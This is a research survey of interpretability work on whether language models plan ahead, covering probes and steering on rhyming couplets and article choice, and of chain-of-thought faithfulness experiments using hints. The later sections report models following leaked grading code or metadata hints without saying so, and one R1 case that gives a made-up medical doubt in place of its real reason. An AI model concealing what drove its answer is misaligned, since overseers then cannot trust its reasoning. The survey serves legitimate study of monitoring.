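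Nicole Ma and Nick Rui used a different control in *Where's the Plan?*, the study that trained probes at the line break in couplets. They first trained probes on ordinary text. Accuracy fell steadily as the probes predicted further ahead, and at eight tokens they did no better than guessing from how common each token is. In couplets, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, but a probe at the line break predicted it far better than the ordinary-text probes did at that distance. In the Gemma-3 family, the line-break probe was also more accurate than a probe one token later, by a margin that grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. So the models do something at the end of a line of verse that they don't do in ordinary text.

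Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that even a perfect probe would not show planning. For example, a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on needs only the latest number to produce the next one, but a probe could predict numbers much later in the sequence.

To test whether models use the information that Dong and colleagues' probes had detected, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the story-animal experiment. Each prompt gave the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced an animal. For Llama-3-8B, which Dong and colleagues had also tested, a probe could again predict which of the four most common animals would appear. Hanna and Ameisen then paired prompts that led to different animals and, at every layer, replaced the first prompt's last-token activations with the second's. If the information the probe detected determined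 the animal, the second prompt's animal should have appeared in the first prompt's story. This happened in fewer than 10% of cases for every model, and the animal usually stayed the same.

The patch left the rest of the prompt unchanged, so the model could have worked out the animal again from the opening sentence. The result therefore shows only that the last token did not control the choice by itself. The model may still have made the choice early somewhere else. Hanna and Ameisen have a second reason to doubt that there was a plan. One continuation had a "small, curious fox" darting into a garage, but many animals could be small and curious, and nothing in the sentence prepares for a fox in particular.

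An early choice of topic seems to have more effect on what follows. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compares open prompts, such as a request to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, with specific prompts about haggis. Instruction-tuned models commit to one topic before their first output token, and disrupting that commitment makes them less certain of each next token. The commitment therefore affects the model's later predictions, but the rise in uncertainty does not show that the model chose its words to reach a particular end.

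### What a causal test requires

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if the same internal representation produces both forward planning, towards a word beyond the next token, and backward planning.

The requirement for backward planning excludes some cases that look like plans. A model completing "The capital of Texas" may already have features for Austin active at "Texas", and removing them may stop it from writing "Austin". But this isn't backward planning, because the model would write "is" before the answer whatever the capital was.

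Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned similar ideas into a procedure that can run on many prompts. They took their features from sparse autoencoders, relatives of transcoders that rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active features. Each feature $f$ has a vector $d_f$ that it adds to the activations. They test a feature in two ways:

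- *Future-token encoding*: a word that comes later in the output is among the tokens that $d_f$ promotes most strongly.
- *Precursor influence*: subtracting $\alpha d_f$ at an earlier token and regenerating the text changes the next token, changes at least one token on the way to the later word, and removes that word from the output.

A feature counts as planning if it promotes a later word and has an effect well before that word appears. If it promotes the word but has an effect only just before the word appears, the model is improvising.

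Nainani and colleagues tried this on Gemma-2-2B with the carrot couplet that Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned. Gemma completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes well enough, but no feature passed both tests. Features for sounds and features for compulsion, as in "had to grab", combined only at the last word. Anthropic's researchers had expected Haiku to improvise in this way.

The same model sometimes planned when writing code. In one task it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which in Python has the index 1. A feature promoting "1" was active several tokens before the 1 was due, when the model was about to write a comma. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead, never wrote the 1, and produced a function that failed its tests. Of 60 programming tasks that the model could solve, the procedure classed 13 as planning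 and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label.

Some plans were wrong. The base version of the model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. When writing a function to compute tetrahedral numbers, it had features for both the correct continuation and an incorrect one, and it followed the incorrect one. Suppressing the features for the incorrect continuation made the model write the correct formula.

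Precursor influence requires only that the words in between change, not that they change to suit a new endpoint, so an intervention that merely disrupts the model could pass. Nainani and colleagues recognise this danger and classify a case as "can't say" when the altered text is gibberish, but a disrupted model can also write fluent text. In the tetrahedral-number task, the earliest feature that they count as planning for a 2 in the formula is in the model's first layer, at the word "find" in the prompt. What to find comes later in the prompt, and a language model cannot look ahead in its input. That feature therefore could not have been a plan for this formula, even though suppressing it led the model to write a different function.

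### From "accountant" back to "an"

In their main example, Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models a sentence defining one profession, followed by "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected continuation is "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to take account of a word it has not written yet.

Researchers tested five models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters on 458 descriptions of professions and objects. All five were good at choosing "a", the more common article. The two smallest never chose "an", and only the 14-billion-parameter model chose it correctly more than 80% of the time. In that model's attribution graph for the accountant prompt, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is". These fed into features that raised the probability of "an".

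To check the graph, the researchers first took prompts that a model had got right and set the features for the planned word to zero. The probability of the correct article fell, but only where that article was "an". They then took prompts that a model had got wrong and multiplied the same features by five. The probability of "an" rose sharply where it was correct, while the probability of "a" again hardly changed. Multiplying randomly chosen features by five did not help, so a large disturbance alone does not explain the improvement.

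The models write "a" by default, so they can get it right without a plan, and removing the plan changes little. This kind of test can therefore detect a plan only when the plan calls for something other than the default, such as "an".

The accountant features might also promote "an" directly, if the vector they add to the activations happens to point partly towards "an". The model would then get the article right without any mechanism for matching articles to nouns. To rule this out, Hanna and Ameisen repeated both interventions while freezing all the other features at their original values, which isolates the planning features' direct effect. With the other features frozen, removing the planning features did less damage, and multiplying them by five lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. Most of the original effect must therefore have passed through other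 features, such as those that promote "an".

The model might treat "an accountant" as one long word, which would not need a plan. Hanna and Ameisen address this possibility with sums. Given five dogs of which four leave, the model should write "there is 1", and it's hard to see "is 1 dog left" as a single word. Their interventions worked here too. The smaller models often wrote things like "there are 1 dog". They could do the sum, but it did not affect the verb.

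The interventions failed on the Spanish articles "el" and "la", where the models had few planning features to change. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with common tasks, and don't have one general mechanism. All of these tasks test planning only one word beyond the next word.

### Steering at a single token

Methods that rely on features need a trained transcoder or autoencoder for every model. Maar and colleagues avoided this by using steering, which let them test 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They collected first lines of couplets from ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "night". To steer from an old rhyme to a new one, they averaged the activations at one token over 85 lines of each family and computed

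$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{h}_{\text{new}} - \bar{h}_{\text{old}})$$

They then added $s$ at that one token in a new line and let the model write the rest. The token was either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. For each model and pair of rhymes, they kept the layer and position with the largest effect.

The first line still ended in the old rhyme, but most models now ended the second line in the new one about as often as they normally rhymed at all. After a first line ending in "brick", Gemma2 9B would normally write "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When the researchers steered it towards words that rhyme with "pain", it tended to write "enduring sun and rain", changing the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

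To test whether such phrases really lead to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete what was left. The prompt "And stood for years, enduring every" no longer contains "brick", the word to rhyme with. If the model still writes "trick" or another word in that rhyme family more often than chance, the words before it must already make that rhyme more likely. They defined chance as the average rate at which completions fell into the other rhyme families. All the models exceeded that rate, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the old one.

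A shared topic could explain part of the result for ordinary lines. A first line that ends in "night" is often about darkness, so a second line on the same subject may end in "light" without any plan to rhyme. The steered lines are better evidence because the first line and its subject stay the same. But an average over lines that end in "night" and "light" probably carries some of their meaning as well as their sound, so steering may shift the topic too.

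Maar and colleagues also steered answers to questions, using pairs of nouns such as "an eye" and "a heart". The article changed along with the noun across all 23 models. Steering might have changed only the word before the answer, and that word might then have led the model to a different answer. They tested this on Gemma3 27B with a question about seven keys, four of them lost, where the right answer is that there are 3. Under steering, the model wrote "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When they typed "is" into the prompt instead of steering, the model never wrote "1", so steering must have changed the number itself, at least on this question. Across all the test questions with the answer 3, steering produced "1" only 9% of the time.

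### How much of the disagreement is real

Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism. Two other studies of couplets reached more cautious conclusions. Hanna and Ameisen found forward planning in the larger Qwen-3 models, but little sign that those models chose the words in between to suit the rhyme. Ma and Rui patched activations between couplets with different rhymes in 14 models, and found that only Gemma-3-27B causally relies on the rhyme information at the line break.

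| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | The average activation for a rhyme, at the last word or the line break | The new rhyme, and words that lead to it more often than chance | Planning in every model |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Features for rhyming sounds, at the end of the first line | The new rhyme, and whether the new words make it easier to reach than the old ones | Forward planning in larger models, little backward planning |
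| Ma and Rui | Gemma-3, Qwen3 and Llama-3, 0.6B to 70B | The whole activation, at the last word or the line break | The new rhyme after a change at the line break | Only Gemma-3-27B |

Maar and colleagues disagree with Ma and Rui mostly about wording, since their results are similar. Ma and Rui's patches worked well at the last word of the first line in most models with at least 3 billion parameters. When they replaced the activations there at every layer, the new rhyme appeared in 76% of samples from Qwen3-32B, 75% from Llama-3.1-70B and 85% from Gemma-3-27B. When they did the same at the line break, the figures were 1%, 2% and 67%. Maar and colleagues had found the same pattern with steering, which worked at the last word in every model but had a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma-3-27B and in Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Ma and Rui also tried steering on their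 largest model from each family, and again only Gemma-3-27B responded at the line break.

The measurements agree, but their interpretation is disputed. Maar and colleagues take a change at the first line's last word as evidence that the model represents a planned rhyme there, whereas Ma and Rui say that the model is just conditioning on that word. Ma and Rui have the stronger argument. The last word is part of the input, and swapping the sound of "brick" for the sound of "pain" may only make the model continue as if the line had ended differently. Any model that can rhyme would then produce a different rhyme, including one that doesn't use the rhyme until it has to produce the rhyming word. A line break has no sound of its own, so the model must have moved or computed any rhyme information found there.

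In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced the rhyme information as it moved from the last word to the line break. Patching the last word changes the rhyme up to about layer 30, after which patching the line break changes it, with a peak of 63% at layer 33. Five attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) carry most of the information. Altering only what those five heads copy from the last word to the line break gave the new rhyme in 57% of samples, while altering random sets of heads had no effect. However, these percentages come from only five pairs of prompts, and the 95% interval for the peak runs from 48% to 78%. Ma and Rui also measured only the final rhyme, so their result shows that the model uses the information, but not that it chooses the intervening words to fit the rhyme.

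Even this model does not depend on the line break alone. Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the last word, to the line break, or to both. The model rhymed and planned well with either one blocked, and failed only when both were. A researcher who blocked just one could easily have concluded that it played no part.

The disagreement over backward planning is harder to explain away, because both Maar and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, by more than random variation in sampling would explain. To test whether they had changed to suit the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed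 the last word from both the original and the steered lines, then had the model finish each one with the steering still on. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the changed words had not made that rhyme more likely.

Hanna and Ameisen's test is harder to pass than Maar and colleagues' regeneration test. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in the prompt and kept steering, so the model had a direct source for the new rhyme and little need for the preceding words to lead to it. Maar and colleagues removed that source, which would reveal even a slight bias in the wording toward the rhyme, and they counted any result above chance. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme features also missed many of them.

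Hanna and Ameisen's own figures may even show that lines written under steering lean slightly away from the original rhyme. When they stopped steering and gave the model one of these lines, it returned to the original rhyme only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the original line. They put little weight on this difference because they had selected couplets in which the model rhymed successfully, which raises the second figure.

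Both teams also describe similar mechanisms. In the Qwen-3 models, features that become active near the end of the second line direct attention back to the end of the first line to retrieve the rhyme. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but mostly affect word choice near the second line's end. In four couplets, patching only those two heads reproduced between 59% and 93% of the effect of steering. Such a mechanism can set up "sun and rain" without having influenced the start of the line.

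Hanna and Ameisen call this local planning, and they could sometimes induce it. In a children's story written by a Qwen-3 model, a girl originally saw a cat and started to follow it. When they boosted a feature for "night", she "saw a cat in the night" instead. Boosting "dream" produced "recurring dream". Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of attempts produced coherent text that both contained the target word and prepared for it.

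This probably explains most of the remaining dispute. The regeneration test removes only the last word of a line, so a model can pass it by preparing just the last two or three words. Cutting the lines off halfway would show how much further back the preparation goes. Maar and colleagues did measure where steering first changes the model's predictions, but a predicted word can change without making the rhyme easier to reach.

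Studies also use different endpoints. In Haiku, the endpoint was a particular word, "rabbit", while most of the work on open models changes a whole rhyme family. When Maar and colleagues tried to make a line end in "light" instead of "night", or the reverse, they could shift the word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. They suspect that planning for a specific word emerges only in larger models.

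Jacopin's work on small open models raises a problem with the evidence from position. Injecting a new word had its largest effect at a single position in all seven setups, as it had in Haiku, but any injected direction has the most effect there, whether or not it represents a plan. When the models wrote whole lines, an injection at the line break almost always determined the next token, but its effect had vanished six words later. A plan for the end of a line should have little effect on the next token and a strong effect on how the line ends.

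Jacopin concludes that the plan was "not recovered", which is weaker than concluding that it does not exist. An earlier version claimed a refutation, but reviewers objected that a plan could take a form these methods miss, and Jacopin accepts the objection. This limitation is serious outside poetry. According to *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), rhymes have distinct features because rhyming verse is common in training data. A search for similar features in code and cooking found none, so the feature-based test could not be run there, though the models might still plan in those subjects. Similarly, an auditor who finds no plan behind a chain of thought cannot rule one out.

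### The same tests on a hinted answer

Suppose a user suggests option B, and a model argues for B without mentioning the suggestion. A probe at the end of the prompt might well detect B. If a researcher changed that representation to C, the model might argue for C and then choose it, which would satisfy both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. With its final answer letter removed, the new argument might also lead to C in a fresh prompt with no suggestion, as the regeneration test requires. A more convincing rationalization would pass that test more clearly.

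This case would be classed as "can't say" under Nainani and colleagues' procedure. Features for B could pass both of its tests, but the procedure uses that label whenever the later word already appears in the prompt, because the model may only be attending to it there. A hinted answer nearly always appears in the prompt, and so do all the options in a multiple-choice question.

Hanna and Ameisen count unfaithful reasoning as a complex form of planning, which the Qwen-3 models were too weak for them to study. A positive result therefore doesn't rule out rationalization. These tests measure how strongly an endpoint chosen early controls the text, so an honest solution could even score lower. If a model's working can overturn its first guess, changing that guess from B to C will have less effect, because sound working will tend to lead back to B. A model that took B from the user and fitted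 every step to it would therefore score higher than one that got B from the question and could still correct it.

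## Testing where the endpoint came from

A planning test can give the same result whether the model got option B from the question itself or from a user's hint. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to change the hint and keep the question the same. Most of this research adds hints to multiple-choice questions, which makes it easy to see whether the answer moved towards the hint.

### One question asked twice

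Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, sets out the usual paired-prompt design in four steps:

1. Ask the question without a hint, and record the answer and the reasoning.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to one option.
3. Keep the cases where the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. Read the reasoning in those cases to see whether it acknowledges the hint.

Suppose the question is which city is furthest north: Rome, Madrid, New York or Istanbul. The answer is Rome, by about a degree of latitude, and the model picks Rome when it has no hint. When it has a hint, its response falls into one of three categories.

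| Hint | Answer with the hint | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Madrid | Madrid | Motivated |
| Madrid | Rome | Resistant |
| Rome | Rome | Aligned |

The model could also respond to the hint for Madrid by choosing New York, but Mirtaheri and Belkin, who defined the categories, found such cases uncommon.

Only a run without the hint can show whether an answer is motivated (the hint changed it) or aligned (the model would have given it anyway). *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests whether models can predict the result of that run. It shows a model its own hinted transcript, asks whether removing the hint would change its answer, and checks the reply against actual reruns. Models trained to predict the effects of other changes to a prompt also became better at this, although the training did not target hints.

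The label "motivated" means only that the answer switched. If the model had first said New York, and a hint for Rome had led it to recall the latitudes correctly, its new answer would also count as motivated. The category therefore includes corrections as well as rationalizations.

The design goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Miles Turpin, Julian Michael and colleagues. They biased prompts, for example by suggesting an answer or always putting the right option first in the worked examples. Young recounts that these biases shifted the models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and that the written explanations did not mention the biases.

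### Chen and colleagues' six hints

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the design to reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Their paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (April 2025), used questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. They tried six hints. The wording of the hints appears in *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a later rerun from the AI safety group Redwood Research.

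| Hint | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The user's opinion that the answer is X, with a request for the model's view |
| Consistency | An earlier reply, attributed to the model, that gives X |
| Visual marker | Ten worked examples with a black square beside an option, then the question with a square beside X |
| Metadata | A block of data about the question that lists X as the answer |
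| Leaked grader | Computer code for marking the question that accepts only X |
| Unauthorized access | A statement that the model has broken into the system and that the answer is X |

Some answers change between runs for reasons unrelated to the hint, and there is no reason for the model to mention the hint in those cases. Chen and colleagues corrected for this. Let $p$ be how often the model switches to the hinted option, $q$ how often it switches to some other option, and $n$ the number of options. If chance switches land evenly on every option, each option attracts $q/(n-2)$ of them, so the share of switches to the hinted option that the hint really caused is

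$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{q}{(n-2)\,p}$$

The corrected rate is the raw acknowledgement rate divided by $\alpha$, up to a maximum of 100%. For example, suppose a model with four options switches to the hinted one 30% of the time and to the other two a combined 10% of the time. Chance then explains 5 of the 30 points, so $\alpha$ is 25/30, or 5/6, and a raw rate of 20% becomes 24%.

Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Further training that rewarded correct answers increased acknowledgement only modestly before the gains levelled off. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so a lack of space probably doesn't explain the omission. The extra length doesn't prove rationalization, because hard questions could both lengthen the reasoning and make a hint more persuasive.

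The correction works less well when the hint is right, because chance switches tend to land on the correct option instead of spreading evenly. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 GPQA questions without a hint. The model got 52 wrong the first time, and 16 of those right the second time. If the prompt had included a correct hint, many of those 16 answers would have counted as silent use of it.

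### Rates on the models of 2026

Anthropic reported that the test had stopped working on later Claude models because they hardly used the hints any more. The Redwood rerun contradicts this, because all thirty models it covers, up to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, sometimes follow incorrect hints. Newer Claude models do so less than the models of early 2025, but Claude Fable 5 does so more than any other Claude model in the rerun. The hints that work have also changed. A user's opinion hardly affects Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, while leaked grading code affects them more than any other hint.

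Models differ widely in how often they acknowledge a hint they have followed. The open-weight reasoning models do this most often. GPT-5 mentioned its hints fairly often, but the GPT-5.6 models rarely do, even though they follow incorrect hints more than most models. The newest closed models show users only a summary of their reasoning, so the full reasoning may include some mentions that the summary omits.

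In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with the metadata hint. They used GPQA questions that each model could usually answer, so a model was less likely to follow the hint just because it didn't know the answer. They measured how often a model followed the hint without acknowledging it, and subtracted how often it chose the same option with no hint. This excess ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. How often a model followed the hint did not predict how often it concealed doing so. GPT-5.5 concealed the most but was only moderately easy to sway, while Gemini 3 Flash was the most easily swayed and about average at concealment.

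These figures aren't comparable with the 25% and 39% of 2025, partly because the rates depend on what is counted as an acknowledgement. Young tested twelve open models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, with DeepSeek R1 at 74.8%, almost twice Chen and colleagues' figure. Young's hints were more explicit, but the judging method also affects the rate. For hints that cite a professor, one method counted acknowledgements in 53.9% of cases and another in 97.3% of the same cases. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) argues from such disagreements that a single rate is not an objective property of a model. The Redwood rerun also got much higher rates for R1 than Chen and colleagues, but came close to their number when it used Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, as the judge.

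Recent models still follow some hints without mentioning them, and the measured rate depends heavily on the model, the hint and the judge.

### Influence, silence and invented reasons

In the paired-prompt design, comparing answers tests whether a hint influenced the model, and reading the reasoning tests whether the model mentioned the hint. Neither step tests whether the reasoning contains invented support for the answer, so an acknowledgement rate of 25% doesn't mean that the other 75% of cases are rationalizations.

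Influence alone may be perfectly reasonable. Suppose a model gives Rome a 40% chance of being right, Madrid 30%, New York 20% and Istanbul 10%. A professor who is right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes fall evenly on the other options, says Madrid. By Bayes' rule, the chance that Madrid is right becomes

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2/3} \approx 0.84$$

so the model ought to switch. If it then writes "I wasn't sure, and the professor says Madrid", nothing is wrong with the reasoning, although the answer turns out to be false. If it gives Madrid's latitude as 43 degrees north, it has invented a reason, since Madrid is at about 40.

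A model may also check a hint and find it correct. This could explain why models in the Redwood rerun followed correct hints more often than incorrect ones but acknowledged them less often. The acknowledgement gap was 34 percentage points for the median model. It shrank to 19 points when the researcher removed questions that the model sometimes got right on its own, but all thirty models still showed a gap. Some of the remaining gap may come from models that used the hint to find a sound argument and then wrote down only the argument.

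In one awkward case from the rerun, DeepSeek R1 had to choose the next step for an 87-year-old patient who was refusing insulin. The question described her as alert, able to understand the consequences and not depressed. Leaked grading code pointed to asking a court to appoint a guardian. In its reasoning, R1 repeatedly concluded that the doctors should respect her refusal, while noting that the code expected the other option, and it finally chose to respect her refusal. But its response to the user recommended the guardian, citing possible "unspoken concerns about subtle cognitive issues", and never mentioned the code.

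Claude Opus 4.8 judged this transcript faithful on the grounds that the reasoning mentions the code and the answer depended on it. Its evidence for the dependence was that R1's own arguments had favoured respecting the refusal. Claude 3 Opus judged the transcript unfaithful because the reasoning contains arguments against relying on the code. For someone who sees only the response, the most important fact is that it gives a made-up doubt as the reason for the recommendation, and neither verdict addresses this.

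Such splits between the reasoning and the response are common. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched by keyword for mentions of the hint in 10,506 answers that a hint had changed. In 55.4% of them, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the response, and in 11.8% it appeared in neither. An auditor who can read only the responses would therefore find no mention of the hint in about 67% of these cases, compared with about 12% for one who can also read the reasoning.

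Silence and invention can also change at different stages of training. Dhoot and colleagues tested four versions of the open model OLMo-3, saved at successive stages, on 100 questions with 20 samples each. After training on example answers, the model followed the metadata hint 19% of the time, usually openly. It would often work out the right answer, note that the metadata gave a different one, and switch to that with a remark such as "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why". After further training on people's or models' preferences between pairs of responses, it followed the hint 15% of the time, but its rate of concealment rose from 43% to 57%. A developer who tracked only how often the model followed hints would have seen an improvement and missed the rise in concealment. In the transcripts from this later stage, the model tended to rework its derivation until it reached the hinted answer,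 then present the result as its own insight.

### Whether silence means false reasoning

The invented latitude and the made-up doubt are false, but a model can leave out a hint without making the rest of its reasoning false. *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning* argues that models write things down when doing so helps them reach an answer. Writing an intermediate result helps because later steps can use it. Repeating a hint that is already in the prompt usually doesn't help, so a model may leave it out without hiding anything.

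On this account, the hint slightly alters many choices the model makes as it writes, such as which fact to recall and whether to question a step. The chance that it writes a sentence in favour of Madrid might rise from 5% to 10%. No single step has to look suspicious, and the model may have no fixed endpoint until late in the text.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this on a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. They chose 40 questions on which a professor's incorrect hint raised the chance of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they took a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut it off after each sentence in turn, pasted each partial chain into a prompt with no hint, and had the model finish it 100 times.

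The longer the pasted text, the more often the model reached the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The word "Wait", which often comes just before the model corrects itself, also appeared 30% less often in hinted reasoning. So the unmentioned hint seems to act through the written steps, partly by making the model less likely to question them. The experiment probably overstates the hint's effect, because every pasted text had originally ended in the hinted answer. Text that had reached the same wrong answer by chance would also push the model towards it, so isolating the hint's effect would require a comparison with such text.

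Zaman and Srivastava found that how much of a hint's effect passes through the written reasoning depends on the type of hint. When metadata stated the answer outright, most of the effect bypassed the reasoning, which they see as a sign of post-hoc rationalization. More of the effect passed through the written steps when the hint was a pattern of black squares. The hinted reasoning made the hinted option more likely and the other options less likely. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove the reasoning is unfaithful, not that all reasoning is faithful.

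They are right about that, but nudged reasoning should still worry an auditor. The forum post that proposed the idea reports informal tests in which other models tried to find the flaw in hinted reasoning. Weaker models found no flaw, and much stronger ones often accepted the reasoning even though they could easily answer the question themselves. A rationalization made of many small, plausible choices may be harder to catch than one with an invented number.

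### Hints that take work to use

The hints described so far make the answer obvious. METR's August 2025 study tested whether models can avoid mentioning a clue that they have to work out. It used maths problems that the model had failed in all ten unaided attempts. The answers were whole numbers, often large, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. The 131 clues ranged from plain statements of the answer to small puzzles, such as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

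The study covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without writing out some reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. Most models ignored the clues unless told to use them, so METR wrote an unusual prompt telling them to. That prompt may also have encouraged them to mention the clues.

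The result depends on a lenient definition of faithfulness. METR counted reasoning as faithful if it showed the main steps from the clue to the answer, even if it misstated where those steps came from. In METR's example, a model passes if it does the clue's arithmetic but writes that the sum came to it in a dream. That may be enough for a monitor, but someone diagnosing rationalization has to look for false accounts like the dream. Under a stricter test, which required models to acknowledge using the clue, they were not reliably faithful even on hard clues.

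Dhoot and colleagues found a similar pattern in their eleven newer models. One of their hard hints gives the answer as $(X + D) \bmod 4$. Counting from A = 0, X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26 and the remainder is 2, which gives option C. With hard hints, the rate of silent following fell close to the no-hint rate for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints, but nearly always openly. Some models could solve certain puzzles without writing anything down and usually wrote out the working anyway, so the need to work in writing doesn't fully explain their openness.

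This helps little in many everyday cases of motivated reasoning, because a model can decode a user's opinion without any work. METR makes the same point, and gives sycophantic answers and biased readings of a résumé as examples of behaviour that the chain of thought may not reveal.

### Hinting at every option

Hinting at each answer option in turn helps distinguish a model that follows any hint from one that checks hints and accepts the good ones, which a single hinted run can't do. Mirtaheri and Belkin did this for thousands of questions with three small models, and later trained probes on the results. The models followed hints least often on algebra problems and most often on common-sense questions, where there are fewer worked steps that could contradict a wrong answer.

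Suppose three models start by answering New York to the question about cities. The first gives whichever city the hint names. The second says New York every time. The third switches to Rome when the hint says Rome, but stays with New York when the hint says Madrid or Istanbul. If we tested only the Rome hint, we would class both the first and third models as motivated. Testing the full set of hints shows that the third model follows the hint only when the hint is correct, as we would expect if the model checks the answer.

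If $m$ of the $n$ hinted runs end in the hinted option, a simple score is

$$\frac{m-1}{n-1}$$

which is 0 for the second model and 1 for the first. The third model scores 1/3, as would a model that follows only the hint for Madrid, so an auditor should look at which hints succeeded as well as at the score.

Because answers vary by chance, each prompt needs many samples. Even then, the experiment measures how the model tends to respond and can't establish where a particular answer came from. Suppose a model says Madrid in 10% of samples without a hint and in 70% with a hint for Madrid. If the hint never turns it away from Madrid, then 60 of every 70 Madrid answers given with the hint are motivated and 10 are aligned. The probability that the hint caused any one of these answers is therefore about 86%.

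Comparing the runs also shows whether the hint changes the model's intermediate steps. If Madrid's latitude is 40 degrees in every run except the one that hints at Madrid, where it becomes 43, the model has changed a premise to fit the answer, as Haiku did with its cosine. If the latitudes stay the same and the model answers Madrid anyway, the hint has changed the answer without changing the facts given to support it.

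## Reading rationalization from the model's activations

A motivated answer and an aligned answer both give the hinted option, so we need a run without the hint to tell them apart. That run isn't always possible, for example when a user's opinion influences a whole conversation. If the model's activations differ between the two cases, a probe could distinguish them using only the hinted run.

Mirtaheri and Belkin looked for such a difference in three small open models: Qwen-3-8B with its reasoning mode on, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B. They added sycophancy, consistency and metadata hints to questions from MMLU, AQuA (algebra), ARC-Challenge (science) and CommonsenseQA. The hints were like those of Chen and colleagues, except that the sycophancy hint cited an expert instead of the user. Consistency hints produced the most motivated answers and metadata hints the fewest.

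They labelled the answers using paired prompts. To test whether activations reveal more than the text does, they removed responses whose reasoning contained the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They checked this filter with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, and found few mentions that it had missed. They did not filter responses to the consistency hints, so some of that reasoning may mention the earlier reply that serves as the hint.

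They recorded the residual stream just before the model wrote its first reasoning token and again at the last one. For most question sets, they trained the probes on 3,200 questions and tested them on 800 others, so a probe could not succeed by memorizing the questions.

### How the probe learns

The simplest probes are linear, which means that they multiply each number in the activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. Mirtaheri and Belkin mainly used a Recursive Feature Machine, which can learn more complicated patterns. It scores a new activation by its similarity to labelled examples. The hard part is deciding what counts as similar, because most of what an activation contains has nothing to do with the hint. For two activations $x$ and $x'$, the similarity is

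$$K(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sqrt{(x-x')^{\top} M (x-x')}\right)$$

where $L$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the matrix $M$ sets how much a difference in each direction counts. The probe learns $M$ in a loop:

1. Fit a predictor $f$ that scores activations by their similarity to the labelled examples.
2. At each training example $x_i$, compute the gradient $\nabla f(x_i)$, the direction in which a small change would raise the score fastest.
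3. Set $M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}$, so that directions with a large effect on the score count for more.
4. Fit the predictor again with the new $M$.

Mirtaheri and Belkin ran ten rounds of the loop, which should shrink a direction that tracks the question's topic and stretch one that tracks whether the model would have picked the hinted option without the hint. The resulting probes mostly beat linear probes, especially before the reasoning, but linear probes did better on Llama at the end of the reasoning.

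### Scores before and after the reasoning

The scores are AUCs, here the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen motivated case above a randomly chosen case of the other class, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

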